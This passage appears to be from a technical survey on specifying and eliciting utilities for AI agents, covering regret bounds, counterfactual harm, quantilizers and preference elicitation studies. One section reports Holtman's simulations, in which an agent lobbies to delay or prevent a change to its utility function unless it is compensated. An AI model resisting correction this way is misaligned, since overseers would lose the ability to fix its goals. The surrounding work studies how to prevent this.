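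The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The true utility must be constant within each category, and the agent must already know the categories' boundaries. Knowing the utility of one category must reveal nothing about the utility of any other, and knowing what is attainable must reveal nothing about what the user likes. Real preferences have far more structure. Someone who would hate to see their savings spent on a chartered jet would also hate to see them spent on a yacht, and one spending limit rules out both. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of generalisation is extreme and leave a fuller one to future work.

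The theorem's minimum is tiny for a few broad categories. In the example above, it would be about 4.4 bits if the booking agent could get the traveller there on time with probability 0.9 in an average environment. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes would not help much, since similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same circumstances. This is plausible for a cluster of nearly identical trips, but not for "on time", which an agent can reach in many different ways. But broad categories break the assumption of constant utility. Making them fine enough to satisfy it also makes each one harder to attain, which increases the information required.

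The theorem is consistent with the regret bound. Suppose every coarse utility is within $e$ of the true one in all reachable states. The best policy is worth at least $V_0$, so the agent's policy is worth at least $V_0 - 2e$, and it avoids catastrophe if $e \le (V_0 - V^\dagger)/2$. With $V_0 = 0.6$ and $V^\dagger = 0.5$, an error of up to 0.05 would be safe at any level of capability. The theorem puts a lower bound on how much the designer would have to specify to achieve that accuracy.

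### Outcomes that differ only in their cause

A category can also leave out why something happened. *Counterfactual harm* illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent whose only categories are "recovered" and "died" is indifferent between them.

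Doctors generally prefer treatment 1, because nobody dies of it. If treatment 2 kills patients regardless of whether they would have survived without it, half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would otherwise have lived. *Counterfactual harm* measures harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. With "no treatment" as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The agent can subtract this harm, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from each treatment's expected utility, and any positive $\lambda$ makes it choose treatment 1.

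The measured harm depends on the default. If treatment 1 were already standard care and served as the default, the harm from treatment 2 would be 0.16, assuming treatment 2's victims would otherwise have had the usual 80% chance of recovery.

Splitting "died" into two categories would express the doctors' preference, but no one can observe whether a particular dead patient would have lived. The agent needs a causal model to estimate how many deaths belong in each category. A designer might try to avoid needing a causal model by giving a death after treatment 2 a utility of −1.5 instead of 0. With recovery worth 1, treatment 2 would score 0.50 and treatment 1 would score 0.80.

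Suppose a new strain kills everyone who goes untreated. Treatment 1 saves 60% of patients and treatment 2 saves 80%. Treatment 2 no longer kills anyone who would have lived without it, but the designer's utilities still favour treatment 1, by 0.60 to 0.50. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Counterfactual harm* proves that for any objective based only on actions, circumstances and observed outcomes, some change in how actions affect outcomes will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The proof requires only that the user's utility depends at least partly on the outcome and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default.

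The difference can matter in practice. In the paper's model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one loses 2% of the benefit but avoids 90% of the expected harm.

### Reserving a category for the unforeseen

The simplest precaution is to add a category for anything the designer did not anticipate and give it a low utility. The agent does not need to recognise unforeseen states reliably for this to work. If the new category is worth 0.05, even a 1% chance that the chartered jet falls into it makes the agent prefer the scheduled flight, because the jet's advantage is only 0.008. The precaution is weaker when the ordinary options are bad. If the best scheduled flight had only a 70% chance of arriving on time and otherwise did not arrive, the jet's chance of falling into the new category would have to be about 30% before the agent preferred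 the scheduled flight.

The agent still needs some sign that a state is unusual. If it records only arrival times, a trip that empties the traveller's bank account looks the same as any other punctual trip. Assigning unusual states to a low-valued category also discourages good surprises, such as a new rail line that the designer did not know about. It may even encourage the agent to stop other people from doing anything unexpected.

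Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule, under which the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any increase in the proxy's value then raises true utility by the same amount. But the agent would have to know what to leave alone, which is difficult when the designer does not know what they have omitted. The rule can also prevent all improvement. In the website example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources to raise revenue or engagement above 1.

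### Limiting the agent's capability

Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with very little information about the user's values can still be useful if it optimises weakly enough. The agent balances its expected proxy reward against a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. For any positive number of bits of information about the user's values, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimisation together achieve more than the contemporary value $V_0$. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others, because otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them. It does not provide a method for finding the right strength. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its original behaviour or stopping training early.

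Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimisation, for example with Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary travel plans is ruinous. A booking agent that chose at random from the top 1% of these would pick a ruinous plan at most 1% of the time, even if every ruinous plan scored highly, whereas an agent that always chose the top plan could pick a ruinous one every time. The drawback is that a quantilizer usually chooses something below the best.

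### Revising the utilities in use

The designer can also correct the utilities as problems appear. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method, the designer finds the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use and names those in the proxy. At the start of the website example, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much utility if the agent uses it for revenue instead of diversity. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable at the margin and the agent should stop. The method is guaranteed to improve utility only if the agent is efficient and changes the world slowly compared with the designer's revisions. If the designer can't assume the agent is efficient, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

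An agent may also have reason to prevent revisions. Suppose the traveller wants to create a separate category, worth 0.20, for trips that use up their savings. The agent currently expects a score of 0.974 from chartering a jet. After the revision, the best it can do is the scheduled flight, at 0.966. It would therefore score higher under its current utilities by booking the jet before the traveller made the change.

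In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) proposes compensating the agent for such losses. A fixed outer reward function reads the current utilities from an input terminal, and authorised people can replace them at any time. When they do, the outer function adds the difference between what the agent expected under the old utilities and what it expects under the new ones. The booking agent would receive 0.008, so its total would be the same with or without the revision.

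Holtman tests this on a simulated car factory. The agent initially assigns a utility of 2 to a petrol car and 1 to an electric car, and people later change the utility of a petrol car to −2. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to delay the change. Lobbying for one step reduces the agent's utility by 2, while each step of delay adds 10. Without compensation, the agent lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the change never happens. With compensation, it never lobbies.

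The compensation works less well in a second simulation, where people sabotage the machines that make petrol cars if they see the factory still using them after the change. The outer function calculates the compensation from a hypothetical future in which the agent ignores the change, and sabotage lowers the value of that future. The agent can sometimes increase its total by delaying the change, so it starts lobbying again when lobbying is moderately effective, but stops when lobbying is more effective still.

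A compensated agent also plans as if its current utilities will never change, which Holtman compares to the behaviour of a bureaucracy. In one simulation, just before its utilities change, the agent stops production to build petrol-car machinery that it never uses. In another, it neglects machines until they break, though it will soon need them to make electric cars. The designer can add a penalty for losing the ability to pursue other goals, but has to anticipate which abilities will matter.

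Revision also depends on people noticing a mistake while they can still correct it. The traveller can add a category for ruinous trips after losing their savings once, but Holtman warns that people may not survive discovering some loopholes.

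## Users who care about different things

If the booking agent serves more than one traveller, it can harm one by using utilities that are accurate for another. If travellers accept the same outcome categories but value them differently, the designer only needs new numbers. Travellers may also need different categories, because states that are nearly equal in value for one can differ greatly in value for another.

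### The same categories with different values

*Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 1998) describes two users, Xaviera and Yvette, who rank three outcomes in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the middle outcome is worth 1/2 to Xaviera and 2/3 to Yvette. If each chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, Xaviera should take the gamble and Yvette should not.

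Similarly, the traveller who values "late" at 0.85 prefers the earlier train to the flight, but an agent using the first traveller's 0.65 would book the flight. If we ignore variation within categories, the agent undervalues every plan by 0.20 times its probability of arriving late. When the agent compares two plans, the error they share cancels, so its regret is at most 0.20 times the difference between their probabilities of arriving late.

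For these two trips the probabilities differ by 0.25, so the limit is 0.05. The actual regret is 0.015, because the flight is worth 0.8975 to this traveller and the train is worth 0.9125.

### Different categories

Suppose a musician travels with an instrument and cares mostly about whether it arrives intact. An on-time arrival is worth between 0.95 and 1.00 to her if the instrument is intact, but only 0.20 to 0.25 if it is damaged. "On time" therefore has a category range of 0.80. Even if the designer uses the midpoint, 0.60, the regret bound is 0.80, which guarantees almost nothing. The agent would be indifferent between two flights that are certain to arrive on time, even if one was certain to damage the instrument.

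The designer can solve this by dividing each delay category in two. The table gives coarse utilities for the first traveller and the musician, with "late" split at 65 minutes as before.

| Delay | First traveller | Musician, instrument intact | Musician, instrument damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.225 |
| Over 10 and up to 65 minutes | 0.725 | 0.90 | 0.175 |
| Over 65 and up to 120 minutes | 0.575 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
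| Not arrived | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

If none of her eight categories has a range above 0.10, the musician's regret bound falls from 0.80 to 0.10.

The difference matters in ordinary choices too. Suppose a flight has a 95% chance of arriving on time and a 5% chance of a short delay, with a 20% chance of damaging the musician's instrument whether or not it is delayed. A train has a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of a short delay, but she can keep the instrument beside her. Using the first traveller's utilities, the agent scores the flight at 0.9625 and the train at 0.875, so it prefers the flight. Under the musician's own utilities, the flight scores about 0.82 and the train 0.945, so booking the flight lowers her expected utility by about 0.12.

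The eight categories are the *common refinement* of the four delay categories and the two instrument categories. This is the coarsest set of categories that keeps every distinction in either of the original sets.

A common refinement preserves every user's guarantee, because each of its categories lies inside one of the user's own and so cannot have a larger range for that user. But the number of categories can grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no concerns like the musician's, combined with four delay categories, give $4 \times 2^{10} = 4{,}096$ categories. Growth is much slower when users divide the same variable. If ten travellers each added one cut to the delay scale, there would be at most 14 categories.

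Even with a large refinement, each user only has to value the distinctions that matter to them. The first traveller's four numbers cover all 4,096 categories. If ten travellers each had one concern besides delay, they would need eight values each, or 80 in total. Valuing every category separately for each of them would take 40,960. The agent also only has to predict the categories that matter to the person it is booking for.

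Even a traveller with all ten concerns would need only 24 values, four for delay and two for each concern, if the concerns were additive. The musician's utilities are not additive, since damage lowers her utility by 0.75 when she arrives on time but by only 0.25 when she never arrives and misses the concert anyway. She could value delay and damage together, and any unrelated concerns separately.

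### Categories that users define for themselves

Users may also use the same word for different categories. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani give the example of a "safe" car in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*. A parent might mean one with air bags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast might mean one with good brakes and roll bars. A designer who listed "safe" as a feature with a single definition would misrepresent at least one of these users.

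Their system learns the user's definition and utilities at the same time. The utility of a product $x$ is

$$u(x) = r(x) + b\,c(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the value of its ordinary features, $c(x)$ is 1 if the product meets the user's definition and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the bonus for meeting it. The system can ask whether the user considers a particular car safe, or which of two cars they prefer. The answer to the second question can be ambiguous, because a user might prefer a car for its safety or for its other features.

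After each answer, the system recommends the product with the smallest maximum regret across all definitions and utilities that fit the answers so far. This often makes a full definition unnecessary. If the answers establish that a user's idea of safety requires side air bags, and no car within the user's budget has them, the user does not need to define "safe" any further.

Boutilier and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on simulated users and products with 20 yes-or-no features. The best strategy switched between the two kinds of question, depending on whether the definition or the other utilities contributed more to the possible regret. When definitions could involve up to five features, about 12 questions halved the largest possible regret. The actual loss fell much faster, to about 2% of the initial regret after ten questions, and the system found the best product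 after about 30 on average. When definitions could involve up to ten features, 100 questions reduced the largest possible regret to about a sixth of its initial level. Results with real users might be worse, since the simulated users never gave inconsistent answers.

The system also needs to know that the user has a concept of safety, and the concept has to be definable using features already in the catalogue. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) deals with users who discover what they care about while looking at options. Its system learns from users' changes to its suggestions and sometimes asks for a critique, which it can turn into a new feature. The paper proves an upper bound on the system's average regret. If a booking agent worked this way, the musician might not mention her instrument until the agent suggested a flight with no room for it in the cabin, and the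 agent would then use her objection to add the missing category.

### Grouping users by the choices they would make

If many people face the same decision, a new user may resemble someone who has already answered detailed questions. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) applies this idea to women choosing prenatal tests.

Their model covered one condition, Down's syndrome, and two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, either of which could cause a miscarriage. Each of the model's 22 outcomes was a sequence of events that specified, for example, which test the woman took, whether she lost the pregnancy and whether the baby had Down's syndrome. The best outcome, with a utility of 1, was a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which the woman knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. The worst, with a utility of 0, was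 the woman's death.

The researchers could not add up separate values for each part of an outcome. For example, a woman who has had a miscarriage will usually want to be able to conceive again, but one who hasn't may or may not want another pregnancy. Measuring a woman's utilities in full would therefore mean asking her for a separate indifference point for each outcome. An earlier study had collected utility functions from 70 people, and Chajewska and colleagues used the 55 that had no missing values.

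They grouped these functions by their consequences for decisions. If a woman has utility function $u$ and a doctor advises her as if she had function $v$, her *utility loss* is

$$UL(u, v) = EU_u(\text{best strategy for } u) - EU_u(\text{best strategy for } v).$$

A woman's regret is the loss she would suffer by following advice meant for another woman. One woman may lose more than the other if they follow each other's advice, so the distance between them was the average of the two losses. Comparing their utilities directly would have given too much weight to miscarriage, which is much less likely than a healthy birth.

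The clustering procedure began with each utility function in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, as measured by the average distance between their members. To represent each group, the researchers then chose the member utility function that minimised the total utility loss within the group. They repeated the procedure for teenagers and for women aged 25, 35 and 45, because the risk of Down's syndrome rises with age.

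Only four of the 18 possible strategies were best for anyone in the database, so four groups were enough to eliminate all loss. The four strategies were the same at every age, though the number of women who preferred each one changed. One suited women who were relatively unconcerned about having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who were very concerned about it. A third suited women who were as afraid of having a child with Down's syndrome as of aborting a healthy fetus. The fourth suited a woman who was very afraid of aborting a healthy fetus and also placed a high value on knowing early.

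A new user would answer a short series of yes-or-no questions about whether she preferred one outcome to another, or to a lottery with fixed odds between the best and worst outcomes. Answering these is easier than finding the exact odds at which she would be indifferent. At each step, the procedure picked the question that best separated the groups, avoiding questions with odds too close to a typical user's indifference point. Teenagers had to answer at most six questions, and 45-year-olds at most five.

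The researchers built the groups and questions from part of the database and measured the loss on the rest, averaging over 10,000 runs. The loss fell steadily as they used more utility functions. It was higher for 45-year-olds, probably because Down's syndrome and miscarriage are both more likely at that age, so small differences in utility can change the best strategy. There were only four strategies, but using more than four groups reduced the loss further at first, because women who want the same strategy can have very different utilities and be hard to identify with a few questions. The loss rose again when there were too many groups.

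The study plots these losses without giving figures, but a later study compares its own losses with them. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used a larger model of the same decision, with 108 outcomes, and utility functions from 51 women. Their program began with the distribution of utilities among the other women, instead of assigning each woman to a group, and asked whichever question would most improve its advice. After an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on age, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, which they describe as comparable to the earlier method's. After an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, it was between 0.001 and 0.015, which they describe as substantially lower.

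The importance of these average losses depends on the utility scale. If the woman's death has a utility of 0, as in the first study, a loss of 0.01 is as bad for her as a 1% chance of dying instead of getting the best outcome. Losses also varied widely between women. The worst was 0.28 with fewer questions and 0.087 with more.

*Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) describes how to learn the distribution of utilities from a database. The paper models this distribution as a mixture of bell curves, which can represent distinct groups without assuming that everyone in a group has the same utilities.

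### Fitting one utility function to everyone's choices

A designer could instead collect choices from many users and fit a single utility function to all of them. Developers of language models commonly do this when they train models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the fitted function can be a poor estimate of the users' average utility.

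The usual method assumes that someone chooses option $x_1$ over option $x_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(u(x_1) - u(x_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

A person who is indifferent between two options chooses each half the time, and a person who values one option 1 unit more than the other chooses it about 73% of the time. Utilities in this model measure how consistently people choose, so they do not run from 0 to 1.

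In a travel version of Aouad and colleagues' main example, an airline asks passengers whether it should require all large bags to go in the hold. Seventy per cent prefer the rule by 1 unit of utility because it speeds up boarding. The other 30% carry instruments and oppose it by 10 units. The rule's average utility is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2.3$, compared with 0 for no rule.

But a randomly chosen passenger favours the rule with probability $0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.512$. A single utility function fitted to these choices therefore gives the rule a utility of about 0.05, so the airline would adopt it. If the musicians opposed the rule by 100 units instead, its average utility would fall to −29.3, but the choices would hardly change because the musicians already reject it almost every time.

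Aouad and colleagues also derive a more general result. Suppose each user's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, $\beta$ is the user's list of weights, and $X$ is the difference between the features of two options. If $X$ follows a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to

$$E_\beta\bigl[w(\beta)\,\beta\bigr], \qquad w(\beta) = E_X\bigl[\sigma'(X^\top \beta)\bigr].$$

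For a user who chooses the first option with probability $p$, the slope $\sigma'$ equals $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 if the user is indifferent and close to 0 if they are almost certain to choose one of the options, so users with strong preferences have the least influence on the result.

Their alternative, the *sign estimator*, selects the utility function that agrees with the most individual choices. Suppose users' deviations from the average utility are symmetric, so that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. Then the option with the higher average utility also wins a majority of choices, and the estimator can recover the average ranking without data on how strongly each person feels.

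The sign estimator would not help the musicians. Their opposition skews the distribution of preferences, and 51.2% of choices still favour the rule, so the estimator would favour it too. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover average utilities from such comparisons for every possible population.

The booking agent also requires more than a ranking of categories, because its choices depend on where the utility of "late" falls between those of the other two. The sign estimator can recover relative sizes when utilities are weighted sums of features. A designer could meet this condition by asking users to compare plans described by the probability of each category, since expected utility is a weighted sum of those probabilities. However, the proven rate of convergence is slow, so halving the error can take about eight times as many choices.

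Aouad and colleagues tested their method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers fitted a list of weights to each simulated person's preferences. They treated the average of these lists as the true value and tried to recover it from sampled choices.

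| Method | Angle from the average weights | Disagreement with the average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 63° | about 12% |
| Sign estimator | 41° | about 8% |

These simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator tolerates some violations of it. Its advantage grew when the researchers increased the variance in preferences twelvefold: disagreement rose to 18.2% for the usual method and 11.2% for the sign estimator. But an angle of 41° is still a large error, and people simulated by language models may vary less than real people do.

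They also tried dividing the simulated users into groups and fitting a separate utility function to each. Two groups recovered the average better than one, but three or five did worse than two, perhaps because each group had less data. None did as well as the sign estimator. This comparison measures how well each method recovers the average, but the main reason to have separate groups is to treat their members differently.

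### Who bears the error

An agent that uses average utilities can serve some users badly, even if the averages are exact. Suppose one traveller in 100 is a musician and the rest do not care about instruments. Damage to an instrument on an on-time trip then lowers the average utility by only $0.75/100 = 0.0075$. The agent would choose a trip on which a musician's instrument was certain to be damaged if that raised the chance of arriving on time instead of slightly late by four percentage points.

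An airline's baggage rule applies to everyone, so some passengers will have to accept a result they dislike. Averaging passengers' utilities is one way to settle such conflicts, if the airline is willing to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A booking agent usually doesn't have this problem, because it can book a different trip for the musician than for other users.

| Specification | What each user must provide | Who bears most of the error |
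|---|---|---|
| One set of categories and utilities for everyone | Nothing | People with unusual concerns or strong minority preferences |
| A set of utilities for each group | A few answers | People who differ from their group's representative or end up in the wrong group |
| Individual categories and utilities | Values for their own categories | People who answer inaccurately or forget a concern |

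Using a single specification for everyone takes the least effort, but some users can suffer serious losses that barely affect the average. If the musician loses 0.50 and the other 99 travellers lose nothing, the average loss is only 0.005. Chajewska, Koller and Parr attribute the recommendation that all women over 35 have prenatal testing to doctors' use of one utility function for every patient. They found that the best choice depended heavily on a woman's attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome.

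When users are grouped, the error depends on how closely members resemble their representative. If the group's coarse utilities are within $e$ of the representative's true utilities, and each member's true utilities are within $d$ of the representative's, then the coarse utilities are within $e + d$ of each member's true utilities. Each member's regret is therefore at most $2(e + d)$. For example, if $e = 0.075$ and $d = 0.10$, regret is at most 0.35.

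The groups in the first prenatal study do not provide this guarantee, because they can include women with very different utilities who want the same strategy. If a new test became available, women in the same group might want different strategies. Groups based on similar utilities would still work with new options, but the designer might need more groups. Either kind of group can also fit a user badly if her preferences are missing from the original database.

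Individual utilities avoid these problems only if people can report them accurately. In *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto analysed answers from 38 students who had valued 42 gambles over how many more years they would live. Only three students' answers fitted any utility function in which a longer life was never worse. One small slip in 42 answers can be enough to fail this test, but the result shows that individual utilities can also contain errors. Ha and colleagues kept a randomly selected consistent subset of each student's answers and grouped the students by how likely they were to disagree about two random gambles.

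A designer can also combine these approaches. The booking agent could start every traveller with the same delay categories and typical utilities, then ask whether they are carrying anything fragile. Most travellers would answer one extra question, and only those who said yes would need to assign a utility to damage.

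## Asking users for their utilities

After a musician tells the booking agent about her instrument, the agent still has to find out how bad damage to it would be for her. The simplest way is to ask. Methods of asking differ in how many questions they need, how hard each question is, and what error remains after the user answers them all.

### How many questions

If the best category has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, each of the others needs one standard gamble, so $K$ categories need $K-2$ gambles. The three delay categories need one, and the musician's eight need six. By contrast, ten yes-or-no attributes combine into 1,024 states, so a user who valued every state separately would have to answer 1,022 gambles, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each.

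Questions about those gambles would also be harder to answer. Braziunas and Boutilier cite research on consumer choice that found people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once.

| What the user values | Gambles for ten yes-or-no attributes | What the user has to imagine | Error left after perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 1,022 | All ten attributes together | None |
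| Each attribute, assuming that utility is additive | 9 | One good attribute among nine bad ones | Any effect of combining attributes |
| Three outcome categories | 1 | A typical case of a broad category | Differences within each category |

The additive method needs only nine gambles because the ten attributes' weights add up to 1, which fixes the last one.

Questions about broad categories are short but vague. Two travellers with identical tastes could give answers that differ by 0.27 if, when asked about arriving "late", one pictures a 15-minute delay and the other a 115-minute delay. Asking about the best and worst state in each category is safer. This takes $2K-2$ gambles, since the best and worst states overall are already fixed at 1 and 0. For the booking agent, the four answers would be 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10, which provide each category's midpoint and range.

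The agent can ask yes-or-no questions about lotteries with fixed odds, as in the prenatal-testing study. Each answer can halve the range of possible utilities, so four answers can narrow it to a sixteenth of its original width. The agent often needs much less precision than that to make a good choice.

### Asking only what the decision needs

Braziunas and Boutilier's *minimax-regret elicitation* recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret across all utility functions that fit the user's answers so far, and asks another question only if that regret is still too high. The system that learned what users meant by a "safe" car chooses its recommendations by the same rule.

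To apply this to the flight and the train from earlier, we set the utility of "on time" to 1 and "not arrived" to 0, and let $v$ be the unknown utility of "late". The flight then has an expected utility of $0.70 + 0.25v$, and the train has $0.50 + 0.50v$.

1. **Find the utilities that are still possible.** Before any questions, $v$ could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. **Find the choice with the smallest worst-case regret.** The flight can be worse than the train by at most 0.05, when $v = 1$. The train can be worse than the flight by 0.20, when $v = 0$. The agent therefore recommends the flight.
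3. **Ask the next question.** The agent asks whether the traveller would prefer a certain late arrival to an even chance of arriving on time or not at all. The first traveller, whose $v$ is about 0.65, says yes, so $v$ is at least 0.5. This leaves the flight's worst-case regret at 0.05, so the agent asks again with a 75% chance of arriving on time. The traveller now prefers the lottery, so $v$ is below 0.75.
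4. **Stop when the worst-case regret is low enough.** The flight is better whenever $v$ is below 0.8, so its worst-case regret is now zero. The agent can book it without knowing $v$ any more precisely.

The traveller who values "late" at 0.85 on the original scale would prefer the certain late arrival both times. These answers would put $v$ between 0.75 and 1. In that range the train's worst-case regret is 0.0125 and the flight's is still 0.05, so the agent would switch to the train.

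In general, if $U$ is the set of utility functions that are still possible, the worst-case regret of option $x$ is

$$MR(x, U) = \max_{x'} \max_{u \in U} \bigl[u(x') - u(x)\bigr],$$

and the method recommends the option that minimises it. This example has only one unknown number, but a generalised additive utility function can have hundreds. To choose among them, Braziunas and Boutilier compare the recommended option with the alternative that gives it its worst-case regret. They then score each unknown number by multiplying three things: the weight of its term in the total utility, how much it affects the difference between those two options, and half the width of its remaining range. The next question asks whether the number with the highest score is above or below the middle of its range.

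Most of their questions are *local*, meaning they concern only a few attributes. For the plane, hotel and breakfast example, a local question might be whether, assuming there is no breakfast, the traveller would prefer a hotel without a plane to a 30% chance of both and a 70% chance of neither. In other local questions, the user compares two partial outcomes without any odds. The method also needs some questions about complete outcomes, to put the different terms on the same scale.

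Braziunas and Boutilier's 26-variable test used a car-rental problem with about 61 billion possible configurations. They represented utility as a sum of 13 terms, each covering at most five attributes, with 378 unknown numbers in total. Fewer than 40 questions reduced the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05. Local questions were enough for this if some involved lotteries. Comparisons without lotteries worked well for about the first ten questions but less well after that. Only strategies that included questions about complete outcomes reduced the regret to zero.

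These results are averages over 20 simulated users who answered without error. Braziunas and Boutilier also assumed the structure of the utility function was already known, so the 40 questions do not include any needed to find out which attributes interact.

The same method can set coarse utilities, but it cannot remove the error within categories. Suppose the agent stops asking when the worst-case regret, measured in coarse utility, is $m$. If the midpoint values are still among the possible utilities, the true regret is at most $m + 2e$, by the same argument as for imperfect search. Booking the flight without asking anything makes $m$ about 0.046 on the original scale, while $2e$ is 0.30. More questions about "late" as a whole could therefore lower the bound only from about 0.35 to 0.30. Splitting the category at 65 minutes would lower $2e$ to 0.15, so the designer would do better to use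 the next question on the new category.

### Straight lines instead of steps

For outcomes with a numerical scale, a *piecewise-linear* utility function, which joins breakpoints with straight lines, can use the user's answers more efficiently than flat bands.

If the true curve has a slope of at most $L$, a flat band of width $w$ with a midpoint value has an error of at most $Lw/2$. If the curve also has a second derivative of at most $M$ in absolute value, a straight line across the same interval has an error of at most $Mw^2/8$. Halving the width therefore halves the error bound for the flat band but quarters it for the line.

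Suppose another traveller minds each extra minute more than the last. Between 10 and 120 minutes, this traveller's utility is $0.80 - 0.30t^2$, where $t$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. The table compares the largest error from flat bands with the best possible boundaries to the largest error from equally spaced breakpoints.

| Utility values specified | Flat bands | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
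| 3 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 9 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

The advantage is smaller for curves with sharp bends. *IncVNM* assumes only that utility never decreases as the outcome improves and that its slope is at most $L$. Under these assumptions, the error of a straight line is at most $Lw/4$. This limit is half the limit for a flat band, and it shrinks only in proportion to the width.

Lines also cannot replace the cuts where utility jumps. The first traveller's utility drops by 0.15 at ten minutes, so any continuous curve must be wrong by at least 0.075 somewhere near that point, however many breakpoints it has. The designer should therefore keep the three categories and draw lines only within them.

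This can be done without more questions. The four answers about the best and worst states already include the two ends of "late", 0.80 and 0.50, and a line between them matches the first traveller's utilities exactly. The largest remaining error is then 0.05, in "not arrived", so the regret bound falls from 0.30 to 0.10. One more question, about a 65-minute delay, would help check the line. The first traveller would answer 0.65, while the traveller with the curved utility would answer 0.725.

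In return, the agent has to predict more. With a flat "late" category, it needs only the probability of arriving late. A line also requires the average delay of late arrivals, and several lines require the probability and average delay for each interval.

### When a straight line reverses a preference

IncVNM calls it a *direction error* when errors between breakpoints reverse a ranking. Suppose the designer uses a single line from 0.80 to 0.50 for the traveller with the curved utility. One plan always arrives 65 minutes late, which is worth 0.725 to this traveller but 0.65 according to the line. Another has a 60% chance of arriving just over 10 minutes late and a 40% chance of arriving 120 minutes late. This plan is worth about 0.68 both to the traveller and according to the line, because the line is exact at both ends. The agent would therefore choose the gamble, although the traveller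 prefers the certain delay.

Direction errors can also corrupt what a system learns. If the traveller reports the correct preference, the system may have to distort its line to fit the answer, or may find that no line fits. IncVNM avoids this by adding a breakpoint at every possible outcome of the products it has just shown the user. The approximation is then exact at those outcomes, so it cannot reverse any comparison between those products. Flat categories could do the same only with a separate category for every outcome, and the user would again have to value states one by one.

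IncVNM displays a list of products and treats the order of the user's clicks as a ranking, instead of asking explicit questions. If a user clicks three of eight stocks, the system infers that they prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to each of the five they did not click. It then looks for the utility curve that fits these seven comparisons with the smallest area between it and the previous curve. The next list favours products with high estimated utility but includes some others so the system can keep learning.

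To allow for mistaken clicks, the system can violate a comparison, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty is larger when the current curve rates the two products very differently, so a mistaken click between two such products distorts the curve more than one between similar products.

The paper tests the system on a simulated risk-averse investor choosing among 463 stocks from the S&P 500. The investor sees eight stocks in each of 580 rounds, with 24 months of returns for each stock. When the investor made no mistaken clicks, IncVNM's top eight stocks were on average about one place away from their positions in the investor's true ranking. A standard formula that weighs average return against variance, without learning from clicks, was off by about 15 places. When half the click sequences contained one random mistake, IncVNM's top eight were off by about two places.

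The paper's figures do not fully support its conclusion that IncVNM gave the best recommendations at every error rate. With mistakes in half the sequences, the stocks IncVNM displayed were off by an average of 15.6 places, while the top eight from the formula, which learned nothing from the user, were off by 14.7. IncVNM had learned a good utility curve, but the lists it displayed included stocks chosen for exploration.

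### Choosing the most informative gamble

Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, return to explicit gambles and try to make each one as informative as possible. They scale outcomes from 0 to 1 and assume that the user is risk-averse, so that each improvement adds less utility than the last, and that the slope of the utility function is at most $L$. At each step, their method finds the outcome whose utility is most uncertain and offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. It sets the lottery's odds in the middle of the possible range, so either answer halves the uncertainty about that outcome's utility.

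For example, if the slope limit is 10, an outcome of 0.1 could initially have any utility from 0.1 to 1. The method therefore starts by asking the user to compare a certain outcome of 0.1 with a lottery that has a 55% chance of the best outcome. An older method, random utility split, chooses the certain outcome at random. If it chose 0.7, the answer would narrow the range much less, because the utility must already be between 0.7 and 1.

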